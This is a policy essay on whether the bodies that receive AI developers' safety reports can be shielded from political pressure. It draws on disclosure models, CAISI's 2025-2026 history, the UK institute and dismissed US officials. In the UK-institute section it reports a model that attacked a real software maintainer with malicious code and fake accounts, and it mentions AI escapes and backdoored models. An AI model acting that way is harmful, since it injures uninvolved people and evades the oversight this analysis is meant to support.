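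Developers can't always send whatever message they like. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models where the sender can say anything with models, which Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, where the sender can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. CAISI's own measurements of an AI system are closer to the second kind. If a recipient knows that a test result exists and the developer won't show it, the recipient will assume it is bad. A developer with a fairly good result then has reason to show it, and so does one with a mediocre result, until only those with the worst results stay silent.

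This argument fails if the recipient doesn't know whether the developer ran the test. For the same reason, a receiving body's silence looks suspicious only if outsiders know it received a report.

Developers also decide what to find out. Pei (2015), *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studied a version of the 1982 model in which the sender pays for information, and found that she doesn't gather information she would later withhold. A developer that doesn't intend to report a weakness might therefore not test for it. This danger seems smaller for tests that help the company sell a reliable product than for tests that mainly interest a regulator, such as a test of how readily a model will rank a government's critics.

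Developers who expect the head to stay silent have another reason to be vague. In an example that again uses illustrative numbers, a developer wants a government agency to stop misusing its model and values disclosure at 50. Filing a candid report costs it 20 whether or not the report is disclosed, because the minister may read it and cancel a contract. The developer will be candid only if it thinks the chance of disclosure is above 40%. If the head faces a 60% chance of dismissal, the developer can predict that she will stay silent, so it files only a vague sentence about "reliability limits in some administrative uses".

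The head then has nothing to suppress, and a later inspection of her files would find no misconduct. A new law protecting her might also seem to have no effect for some time, because developers would keep filing vague reports until they believed she would disclose a candid one.

### Three recipients, or three subordinates

Sending a developer's report to three bodies instead of one is similar to a division that Laffont and Martimort (1999) modelled in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*. They assumed that regulators are self-interested and may collude with the company they regulate, and found that splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can make collusion less of a problem.

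A single regulator who knows everything about a company also knows how much it would lose if the facts came out, and can demand a lot in return for silence. If another regulator holds some of the information, neither knows exactly what the other has learned. Each must then offer a deal the company would accept whatever the other has found, which limits how much either can demand. With less to gain from a secret deal, each regulator is easier to keep honest. The result held when Laffont and Martimort changed what the company wanted and the order in which the parties acted. But dividing the work makes decisions harder to coordinate.

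When several bodies receive copies of the same report, any one of them can disclose all of it. Suppose there are three bodies and each discloses with probability 0.3. If they act independently, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the chance that at least one discloses is about 0.66. That is more than twice the chance with a single recipient.

The gain disappears if one person, such as the president, can dismiss all three heads. Their decisions may then all depend on whether he is angry enough to punish disclosure. All three disclose on the 30% of occasions when he isn't, and none does on the other 70%, so the chance of disclosure is still 0.3. If two heads answer to the president and the third answers to a governor who decides separately, the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. The number of people who can dismiss the recipients therefore matters more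 than the number of recipients. A report to CAISI, the NSA and California's emergency office would have three recipients but only two people who could dismiss their heads.

The number of independent recipients also affects what developers file. The developer in the earlier example would be candid only if the chance of disclosure were above 40%. With one recipient, or three who answer to the same president, the chance is 30%, so the developer files a vague report. With three independent recipients, the chance is 66%, so it files a full account. The public's chance of learning the facts therefore rises from nearly zero to about two in three. This assumes that extra recipients don't make candor riskier for the developer, which may be wrong, since each one could leak trade secrets.

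Independent recipients may also rely on one another, and each might leave the risk of disclosing a report to the two others who have it. If that halved each recipient's probability of disclosing it from 0.3 to 0.15, the chance that at least one did so would be only about 0.39, not quite enough for the developer to be candid. Having other recipients could also make each one more likely to disclose, because a head who withholds a report looks much worse if somebody else then publishes it. The models described here don't show which effect is stronger. Several existing proposals for AI reporting use more than one recipient, so their value depends partly on the answer.

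### When politicians do the job better

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), asked which public tasks should go to elected politicians and which to independent officials. In their model, the result of a policy is the sum of the policymaker's ability and effort. The policymaker chooses how hard to work before knowing their own ability, and outsiders see only the result. A politician needs a result just good enough for voters to re-elect him, while an official wants professional peers and possible employers to think she is as able as possible.

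When ability varies widely between people, officials work harder because a good result is convincing evidence of talent. Politicians work less hard because their results, and so their chances of re-election, depend less on effort. Alesina and Tabellini therefore preferred officials for technical tasks that depend more on ability than on effort, and politicians for tasks where effort matters more or people are about equally able. Adding random noise to the results made both work less hard, so it favored neither.

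The companion article, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008), covers several tasks at once. Politicians do better when it isn't clear what society wants, when flexibility is valuable, or when policies affect one another and the losers need compensation. Tasks are better left to officials when politicians would focus too much on the short term or when interest groups have a lot at stake.

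Applied to AI, these results favour dividing the work between different people. Deciding whether a model can really help someone make a nerve agent is a technical task that some people can do much better than others. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and small businesses depend on would create winners and losers, and people disagree about how much risk to accept. Politicians have a good claim to decide whether to withdraw it, so long as they can't also suppress the technical finding.

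The model fits badly when the report is about the politician. Alesina and Tabellini assumed that voters can see the result of a policy, though perhaps with random error, whereas an incumbent can suppress a report on purpose. So neither article gives much reason to let incumbents control reports about themselves. The 2007 article also found that politicians prefer to keep the power to distribute benefits, even if voters would rather give it to a fair-minded official, because that power helps them win elections. They might well keep control of damaging information for the same reason.

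Capture by industry is a better argument for political control. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, officials work hard to impress future employers. Many of an AI evaluator's likely future employers are the companies whose models she tests, and they may prefer a lenient evaluator to a brilliant one. In Tirole's terms, the prospect of a job at a developer is a hidden reward.

The head from the worked example might act differently if the report were about a company. She still values her post at 100 and disclosure at 20, but the company will give her a later job worth 30 if she buries the report. If nobody can dismiss her, she buries it, because 30 is more than 20. But if there is a 20% chance that a minister finds out and dismisses her, burying the report has an expected loss of 20. Her net gain from burying it falls to 10, which is less than the 20 she gets from disclosure, so she discloses.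 The minister's power to dismiss her at will encourages disclosure here, provided the minister wants the truth about the company and has some way to learn it.

Outside groups could provide the same check without a minister. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator that may side with the industry and advocacy groups that can challenge its proposals at a public hearing. How well this works depends on how effective the groups are as watchdogs. For AI reports, they would have little information to use, because most of the filings are confidential.

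### A recipient who doesn't understand the report

These models' least realistic assumption when applied to AI is that the supervisor understands what she sees. The engineer in Tirole's model can recognise a faulty part but may not admit to having seen it. The head of a receiving body may get 80 pages on how an AI model behaved in tests that the developer designed, and have nobody on her staff who can tell whether the results are reassuring. She could then stay silent even if nobody pressured her.

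The chance that a body discloses a damaging report is the probability that its staff understand the report multiplied by the probability that its head then discloses it. If the head cannot be dismissed and discloses every damaging report her staff understand, but they understand only one in five, the chance is 20%. If another body's staff understand four in five, but its head can be dismissed and discloses only 30% of those, the chance is 24%. Neither reaches the 40% that the developer in the earlier example required. A body with the first head's protection and the second body's staff would disclose 80%. On these illustrative numbers, protection from dismissal raises the chance of disclosure by four times as many percentage points in the more competent body as in the less competent one.

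Having several recipients partly makes up for this, but not if none of them has the expertise. If three independent bodies with unprotected heads each understand 80% of reports and disclose 30% of those they understand, the chance that at least one discloses a given report is about 56%. If each understands only 20%, the chance is about 17%. Even that is optimistic, because a vaguely worded report is likely to confuse all three bodies at once. Governments also seem to have few people who can evaluate frontier models. The AI Office's safety team, for example, has 38 staff. If a government split one such team among three recipients, each might understand less than the original team did.

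## How the US testing centre fared under political direction, 2025 to 2026

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, is an expert body whose head has no protection from dismissal. It has about 30 staff, by Gold's count, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that many people consider them some of the best technical talent in Washington. Between June 2025 and November 2026, the centre lost two heads, changed its name twice, and came under new restrictions on what it could publish.

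The evidence for these events is uneven. Official documents establish the two new names and most of what the centre has published, and named spokespeople confirmed one resignation. But nearly everything about who gave orders inside the administration, and why, comes from journalists' anonymous sources. These sources may be well informed, but some were probably on the losing side of a bureaucratic fight.

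### The renaming of June 2025

NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the centre, presented the centre's first change of name as a reform announced by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick under President Trump's direction. The centre stayed inside NIST and became the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick had explained at an awards ceremony on 27 May that companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked, and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

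The centre's new mission also included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It therefore had to defend the companies whose models it tests, much as the EU's AI Office has to promote the industry it supervises. The centre continued testing, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

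### Four days in April 2026

Collin Burns, a researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, lost his job running the centre in April 2026, four days after he started. Less than two months earlier, Hegseth had announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised where he had worked. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gave the administration's version, in which Burns was still in the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead.

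The two versions differ on whether Burns had taken office yet, which would matter to a court but probably not to the next candidate from an unpopular company.

A reasonable argument against appointing him is that he would have been testing models from Anthropic, his former employer, while the government was fighting the company in court, and any finding in Anthropic's favour would have looked suspect. If the worry was security, though, it is hard to reconcile with an Axios report, cited by the Daily Signal, that the NSA was using Anthropic's powerful new model, Mythos Preview, at the time.

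Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a frontier developer. If the White House rules out candidates from whichever developer it is quarrelling with, the centre will find it harder to hire people who can understand what developers send it.

### An announcement that lasted less than a week

On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The notice has been deleted, but part of it survives in an email NIST sent to subscribers, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to the email, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives.

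The web page was gone by the afternoon of Monday 11 May. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that Reuters found an error message at the link, which later led to the centre's home page. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. Gold's anonymous sources said the White House had told the centre that the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning. That was presumably the order of 2 June, which gave the NSA the leading role in testing.

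The deletion hid very little, because NIST had already emailed the news and journalists had covered it. The White House also seems to have left the agreements in place. Gold also reported that the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept its staff out of meetings between agencies. Those instructions could do more harm than the deletion. CAISI can't give orders, so a tester who finds a serious flaw needs to persuade another agency to act, and those meetings are an obvious place to do that.

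At the end of May, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, which was set up under Biden to help develop guidelines and standards. The National (2026) reported that the group would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups working on measurement and evaluation.

### The halt on published evaluations

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, replying that AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort".

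According to the Journal, the main reason was national security. Officials increasingly feared that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed public account of how a model breaks into a network might well help an attacker, which is a reason to delay some findings and remove details from others. It is a weaker reason to stop public reports altogether, since researchers routinely publish software flaws once the supplier has had time to fix them.

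Gold also reported that some people in Washington defended the flexible approach by saying AI was changing so fast that any fixed system of regulation would soon be out of date. That argument supports voluntary tests that officials can revise, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't see the results.

Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that outside researchers build on published findings, and that the centre's public work on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones.

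Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August asking the department to justify the changes of leadership, the deleted notice and the halt on reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He was particularly concerned about reports that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study how far those models follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate".

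Both men stressed competition with China, and neither mentioned that the centre might learn something embarrassing about the American government. So publishing the centre's work has some support in both parties, but that support might not extend to a finding that a federal agency was misusing a model.

The centre still published some work. After the reported halt, it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had launched on 16 June. In July it and the UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. NIST's news list also includes new guidance for developers and a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on how to measure the extra ability that AI gives its users. On 2 November the agency published its findings from a May workshop on AI incidents, which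 had more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

Both of those assessments concern Chinese models, and NIST's list includes none of an American model after the halt. The centre's two DeepSeek evaluations from before the halt were also of Chinese models, so the public may have lost less than the headlines suggested. It mainly lost the prospect of seeing results from the new agreements with American companies. Officials expected the centre to continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. The centre could still help the government discipline a company, but outsiders could no longer use its findings to judge the government's actions.

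### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

The export control on Anthropic's models shows why outsiders might want those findings. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, because officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. Sy and Hudgins of PBS called the move unprecedented. Anthropic objected that the government was overreacting and had not based its actions on technical facts.

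CAISI's staff were in a good position to judge who was right. According to Transformer, they seem to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and officials had briefed Fall on what it could do. The tests apparently had little influence on the decision, even though CAISI's own department issued the order. Transformer cited a Politico list of the officials who gave their views when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list included Lutnick, Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the head of export controls and several White House aides, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

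Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Wiles did not deal with AI policy day to day, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but Bessent had persuaded her to take the danger to the financial sector seriously. Anthropic eventually released both models widely.

Transformer's article argues for a stronger CAISI, so it may stress how badly the administration used the centre, but its account is consistent with Gold's. If the centre had published its test results, readers could have judged whether Mythos was dangerous enough to justify the order or whether the administration was punishing a company it was already fighting in court. But officials had reportedly stopped the centre's public reports shortly before.

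### An acting director with another job

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A named Commerce Department spokesman confirmed his departure to Axios' *Scoop*. The department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). An unnamed official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Khanna's letter calls the departure a resignation in one place and elsewhere cites public reporting that the White House had "ousted" Fall. There is little public evidence that he was ousted.

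The acting director is Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST. He is a mechanical engineer and a former dean at Purdue University. Trump nominated him in October 2025 and the Senate confirmed him in May 2026, according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026). He still held both posts when the Associated Press reported on the centre on 8 November, more than three months after the department promised a successor within weeks.

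Nothing in Raman's career suggests that he would suppress a finding to please the White House. But he runs NIST, a large agency, which limits the time he can give to CAISI, a unit of 30 people. He also has more to lose than a director whose only post is at CAISI. If a dispute over one of the centre's reports angered the president, Raman could lose both posts.

### The framework the White House kept private

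In August, officials finished the voluntary framework that the June executive order had asked for and presented it to the participating companies. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, citing three anonymous sources, that the White House would not publish the framework and would share its details only with those companies. The White House declined to comment. The order does not require publication.

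Outsiders therefore don't know what developers have agreed to tell the government, which makes it difficult to notice when a report is missing. The order also called for the framework to cover nondisclosure. If those terms bind the companies as well as officials, a developer might have promised not to take a worrying result to Congress. Some secrecy makes sense, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. But the rules on who sees the results could be public without revealing the tests.

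### A second new name and a line to the White House

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*). Trump later said he considered the new term more accurate (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). NIST's web staff edited the agency's AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), the day after Trump signed the order.

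CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, at about the same time. The earliest dated document with the new name seems to be *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued on 16 October. The change therefore probably happened between 29 September and 16 October. The order on terminology is the likely reason, although it doesn't explain why "advancing innovation" now comes before standards. NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives no date or reason for the change.

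The mission on that page is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is still meant to be the industry's primary point of contact in the government and to coordinate with other agencies. Its stated job was the same even after the White House had kept it out of meetings and given the lead on cyber testing to the NSA.

The October guidance asks developers to notify the government when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security controls. This is useful for incidents like the escapes of summer 2026. It would not cover the federal agency that had a model rank opposition organisers, because the agency instructed the model to do it. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA also treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so actions arising from a secret loyalty trained into a model would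 probably not be covered either.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not identify. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials who withheld their names to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that this group has no statutory authority. One of its four leaders is Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. Nobody has said publicly that the centre reports to this group.

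There is less evidence for the new reporting line than for most of the earlier events, but the line would matter a great deal for reports about the government. The president could always have asked Lutnick for anything the centre knew, but a request through the department passes several officials who might object or record it. With an informal line, White House staff could learn about a complaint against a federal agency before the centre had checked it, and a developer who suspected this would be foolish to write candidly.

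Some people told the Associated Press that the arrangement could also help the centre, because being closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. That hope is reasonable, since officials largely ignored the centre's work in the Mythos episode. A direct line to the White House could make it more likely that someone acts on a report about a company, but it could also make a report about the White House less likely to be made public.

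### What protection from dismissal would have changed

The table sets each event against the six levers and the four steps of a report.

| Date | Event | Evidence | Lever | Step most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Lutnick renames the centre and narrows its work | Official documents | Reorganisation and instruction | Acted on |
| April 2026 | Burns loses the post after four days | Anonymous sources; administration disputes that he had started | Dismissal or appointment | Understood |
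| May 2026 | Centre deletes its notice about agreements | Reuters checked the deletion; anonymous sources gave the reason | Control of publication | Disclosed |
| May 2026 onwards | White House keeps staff out of meetings between agencies | Anonymous sources | Instruction | Acted on |
| June 2026 | Officials halt public evaluations | Anonymous sources | Control of publication | Disclosed |
| June 2026 | Officials restrict Mythos and Fable with little regard to the centre's tests | Mostly anonymous sources | None needed | Acted on |
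| July 2026 | Fall resigns and the post stays vacant | Named spokespeople | Appointment or vacancy | Acted on |
| August 2026 | White House withholds the framework | Anonymous sources | Control of publication | Disclosed |
| Autumn 2026 | Staff get a request to report informally to the White House | Two anonymous sources | Instruction | Filed candidly |

Burns might have kept his job if Congress had given the centre's head a five-year term in 2025, with dismissal only for cause, and the courts had upheld it, since having worked for Anthropic is not neglect of duty. If the administration's account is right, though, he hadn't taken office, so the protection would not yet have applied. A protected head could also have turned down an informal White House request with much less fear of dismissal.

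Protection from dismissal would probably not have prevented most of the other events. The Commerce Secretary could still have ordered the head to take down a web page or hold back a report, and refusing a lawful order might have counted as cause for dismissal. To publish against the Secretary's wishes, the head would have needed a legal right or duty to publish, which job security does not provide. Protection from dismissal also would not have made the officials who restricted Mythos read the centre's results first, or filled the post after Fall resigned.

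This exercise may understate the value of protection. A director who couldn't easily be dismissed might have told a congressional committee about the halt in June, or argued harder against it in private, though it is not publicly known how hard Fall argued.

### The British institute

The UK AISI has no more formal independence than CAISI does. If formal independence determined what such bodies publish, the two should have similar publication records.

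In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about one of its own tests that had gone wrong in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access with its cyber safeguards switched off. It reported that the episode caused no harm, then reran the scenario to find out why the model had done this. The model attacked just as often when researchers told it that the target was a real, uninvolved person.

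On 1 December the institute published results on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In every completed run, the models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute disclosed that it had mistakenly given the models extra access at the start and that nobody was actively defending the network. It still concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. In June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing findings of this kind about American models.

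Money explains some of the difference. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI, including half of a two-year $10 million loan, which made the British budget almost six times as large. Either way, the British institute gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, and it has more than three times as many staff. Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. But CAISI was stopped from publishing in June 2026, which implies that it had results to publish.

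A better explanation for the gap in publications is that British ministers have had less reason to interfere. The December report covered an American company's models and showed that a British institute could test them well. CAISI's findings could have affected its own government's dispute with Anthropic and a contest among the NSA, the Treasury and the White House over who should control testing.

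The October report is a harder test, because it embarrassed part of the British government. The institute's officials still published it, and were publishing critical results as late as December. This is some evidence that a body without formal independence can disclose awkward facts. But the mistake was the officials' own, and no minister had ordered it. The institute would also have struggled to keep it secret, since Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident the same month.

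Closeness to politicians seems to have helped the institute in some ways. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer reported that the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, for example. An interim director, formerly at the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, took over the institute in September 2025, so temporary leadership alone can't explain CAISI's troubles either.

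With only two institutes to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from money, ministers' attitudes, the British civil service's traditions or the fact that most frontier developers are American. Nor can anyone tell from CAISI's record how much of the effect came from Burns's removal and how much from the publication halt six or seven weeks later. The centre published less because officials told it to, and there is no public evidence that its testers softened a finding out of fear. There is also no public sign that either institute has received a report from a developer about misuse of a model by the institute's own government. The British institute has shown that an unprotected body can publish when ministers allow it, but it has not yet had to publish something that ministers badly wanted to keep secret.

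## What happened when officials who report unwelcome facts were dismissed

CAISI published less because officials told it to, and outsiders can't tell whether its testers also held anything back. Four other federal bodies have longer public records. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 17 inspectors general, three members of a board that reviews government surveillance, and two members of the FTC. The first three exist mainly to inform Congress and the public, while the FTC is a regulator that also publishes studies and policy statements.

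Dismissing an official can change what such a body publishes in three ways. The body may have too few people left in office to act, decisions may pass to people who reach different conclusions, or the remaining officials may leave things out from fear.

These cases are well known because the dismissals caused an uproar, and this limits what we can learn from them. All four involve one president and little more than six months, and there is no comparison group of similar bodies that he left alone. They can show that a dismissal may have a particular effect, or that it doesn't always, but not how often it does. They also leave out officials who kept their jobs by staying silent.

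| Body | Statute's limit on dismissal | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | None; a four-year term "unless sooner removed" | The jobs figures were "rigged" | Senate confirmed a successor in August 2026 |
| Inspectors general | 30 days' notice to Congress, with reasons | "Changing priorities" | Judge found the dismissals unlawful but reinstated nobody |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | None in express words | None | Appeal still undecided in mid-November 2026 |
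| FTC | For cause only | Service inconsistent with the administration's priorities | Supreme Court ruled for the president in June 2026 |

These officials' legal protection against dismissal ranged from none to a rule that they could be removed only for cause, but none of them seems to have got the job back for more than a few weeks.

### The jobs figures after August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and that its estimates for May and June had been 258,000 too high. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He posted that the figures "were RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", and accused her of inflating job growth in 2024 to help Kamala Harris.

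According to *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026), the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation. Trump complained that the bureau had overstated employment by 818,000 and later by another 112,000, but the bureau had published both corrections before election day, which counts against the idea that it was trying to help Harris.

McEntarfer's deputy, a career official, took over as acting commissioner. Five weeks later the bureau published the next jobs report on schedule, and it was worse than the one that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Employers had added 22,000 jobs in August, and the revised figure for June was a loss of 13,000, the first monthly loss since 2020.

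Trump's first choice to replace her was E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly report. Trump withdrew the nomination at the end of September. On 7 August 2026, the Senate eventually confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the bureau in 2015. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) said the choice might ease worries about trust. Matsumoto was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump picked him, so he already knew the president's staff, but his background is very different from Antoni's.

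The figures probably held up because the commissioner has little to do with producing them. Career staff compile them from large surveys, using published methods, and the commissioner sees the result only once it is finished. The bureau announces its release dates well in advance. Falsifying a jobs report would take the help of many statisticians, and later revisions against tax records might still expose the fraud.

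A government shutdown in autumn 2025 stopped the bureau's staff from collecting data, which delayed releases and meant that the bureau never published an unemployment rate for October. The bureau sometimes changes its methods for technical reasons, but nobody has shown that it changed one to please the White House.

Staff shortages may be a bigger threat to the bureau's figures than McEntarfer's dismissal. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the bureau and the Census Bureau have lost many people, and that experts expect replacing their knowledge to take time. A rule that the commissioner can be dismissed only for cause would not fix these shortages. Less accurate figures might also need larger revisions, which would make it easier for a president to claim they were rigged.

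It is harder to establish whether the public trusts the figures less. Bloom and colleagues approached the question indirectly, using an index that counts newspaper articles mentioning uncertainty about economic policy. The index's average rose sharply between the week before the dismissal and the week that began that day. They used earlier research on how uncertainty affects investment and hiring to estimate that a rise of this size would reduce economic output by about $20 billion. Comparing this with the bureau's total budget of $704 million, they concluded that preserving trust in its figures is worth about $25 for every dollar the government spends on the bureau.

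The $20 billion estimate may be right, but it looks more like a rough guess at what distrust could cost than a measurement of it. The index measures what journalists write about, not whether anyone believes the bureau. The jobs report was also alarming in itself, and on 31 July Trump had ordered new tariff rates for dozens of countries, so it is hard to attribute the whole rise to one dismissal. In addition, Groshen is a former commissioner of the bureau, and McEntarfer commented on the paper.

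The September figures in this case are encouraging for a body that receives AI reports, but their heavy dependence on routine is discouraging. Everyone knows when a jobs report is due. A developer's confidential incident report has no set date, and if an official sets it aside, no investor or journalist will be waiting for it.

### Inspectors general and a rule about notice

Inspectors general are auditors inside federal departments who look for waste, fraud and misconduct and report to both Congress and the department's head. They are probably the closest existing American officials to a recipient of AI reports who would have to report on the government's own use of AI. Congress created most of the posts after Watergate to give departments an independent auditor.

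The president has always been able to dismiss inspectors general, though since 2008 he has had to give Congress 30 days' notice. In 2020 Trump removed two, saying he had lost confidence in them, and refused to tell Congress more. Congress responded in 2022 by also requiring a detailed, specific reason for each dismissal, according to The Washington Times (2025). On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in short emails, without giving Congress the notice or the detailed reasons.

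Eight of them sued, led by Robert Storch, the former Defense Department inspector general. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, as Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reported. She still refused to reinstate them. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress the notice and dismissed them again a month later. She wrote that the "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

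Her reasoning makes sense if the rule is meant to protect an inspector's job. But the 30 days also give Congress time to ask an inspector about his current work while he still has access to his files. She ruled eight months after the dismissals, when that chance had passed, and no order about back pay could restore it. *Slaughter* has since made reinstatement even less likely.

The inspectors' offices stayed open, with deputies as acting heads, and career auditors kept working. The Pentagon's office was still able to investigate Hegseth. In March 2025 he sent details of imminent air strikes in Yemen to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app, without realising that the group included a journalist. The Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and its senior Democrat asked the inspector general's office to investigate. Steven Stebbins, who had taken over after Storch's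 dismissal, published the findings in December. He concluded that Hegseth had broken department policy and that sending the information that way could have endangered American pilots.

Stebbins reported on the head of his own department even though he had no protected term and his predecessor had lost the same post a little over ten months earlier. This is the strongest evidence in the four cases against the claim that only a protected official can check incumbents.

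But the circumstances helped Stebbins a great deal. The journalist had already published the messages, and senators from both parties had publicly asked for an investigation and were waiting for the result, so Stebbins could hardly have suppressed the matter. If the only evidence had been a confidential letter from a software supplier, suppressing it would have been much easier, and nobody can say whether he would still have published.

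Another inspector general fared worse. On 10 February 2025 the office of Paul Martin, at the Agency for International Development, warned that the administration's cuts and freeze had left $489 million of food aid at risk of spoiling. Trump dismissed Martin the next day. The White House gave no reason, so the connection is an inference, though an easy one to make. The dismissal could not undo the warning, which was already public, but it could show other inspectors that they might lose their jobs for publishing one.

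The White House could also make inspectors' work less visible without dismissing anyone. In October 2025 its budget office withheld money from the inspectors' joint council, and the website where the public could search their reports went offline for a time. Inspectors at individual departments could still write what they liked, but their reports were harder for Congress and reporters to find.

### A surveillance board with one member

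The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews federal counterterrorism programmes, many of them secret, and advises Congress and the president on whether they respect people's rights. It can't fine or prosecute anyone. In 2014 a majority of the board, drawing on confidential information, concluded that the NSA had no adequate legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the programme the following year.

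On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats and told them to resign within two days or be dismissed. They refused, and Trump dismissed them. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, noted that the White House had offered no basis for the dismissals. Another seat was already vacant, so only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams. The board needs three members for a quorum, without which it cannot take formal decisions.

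Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Trump had nominated both in 2018. They argued that the dismissals were meant to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated civil liberties, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

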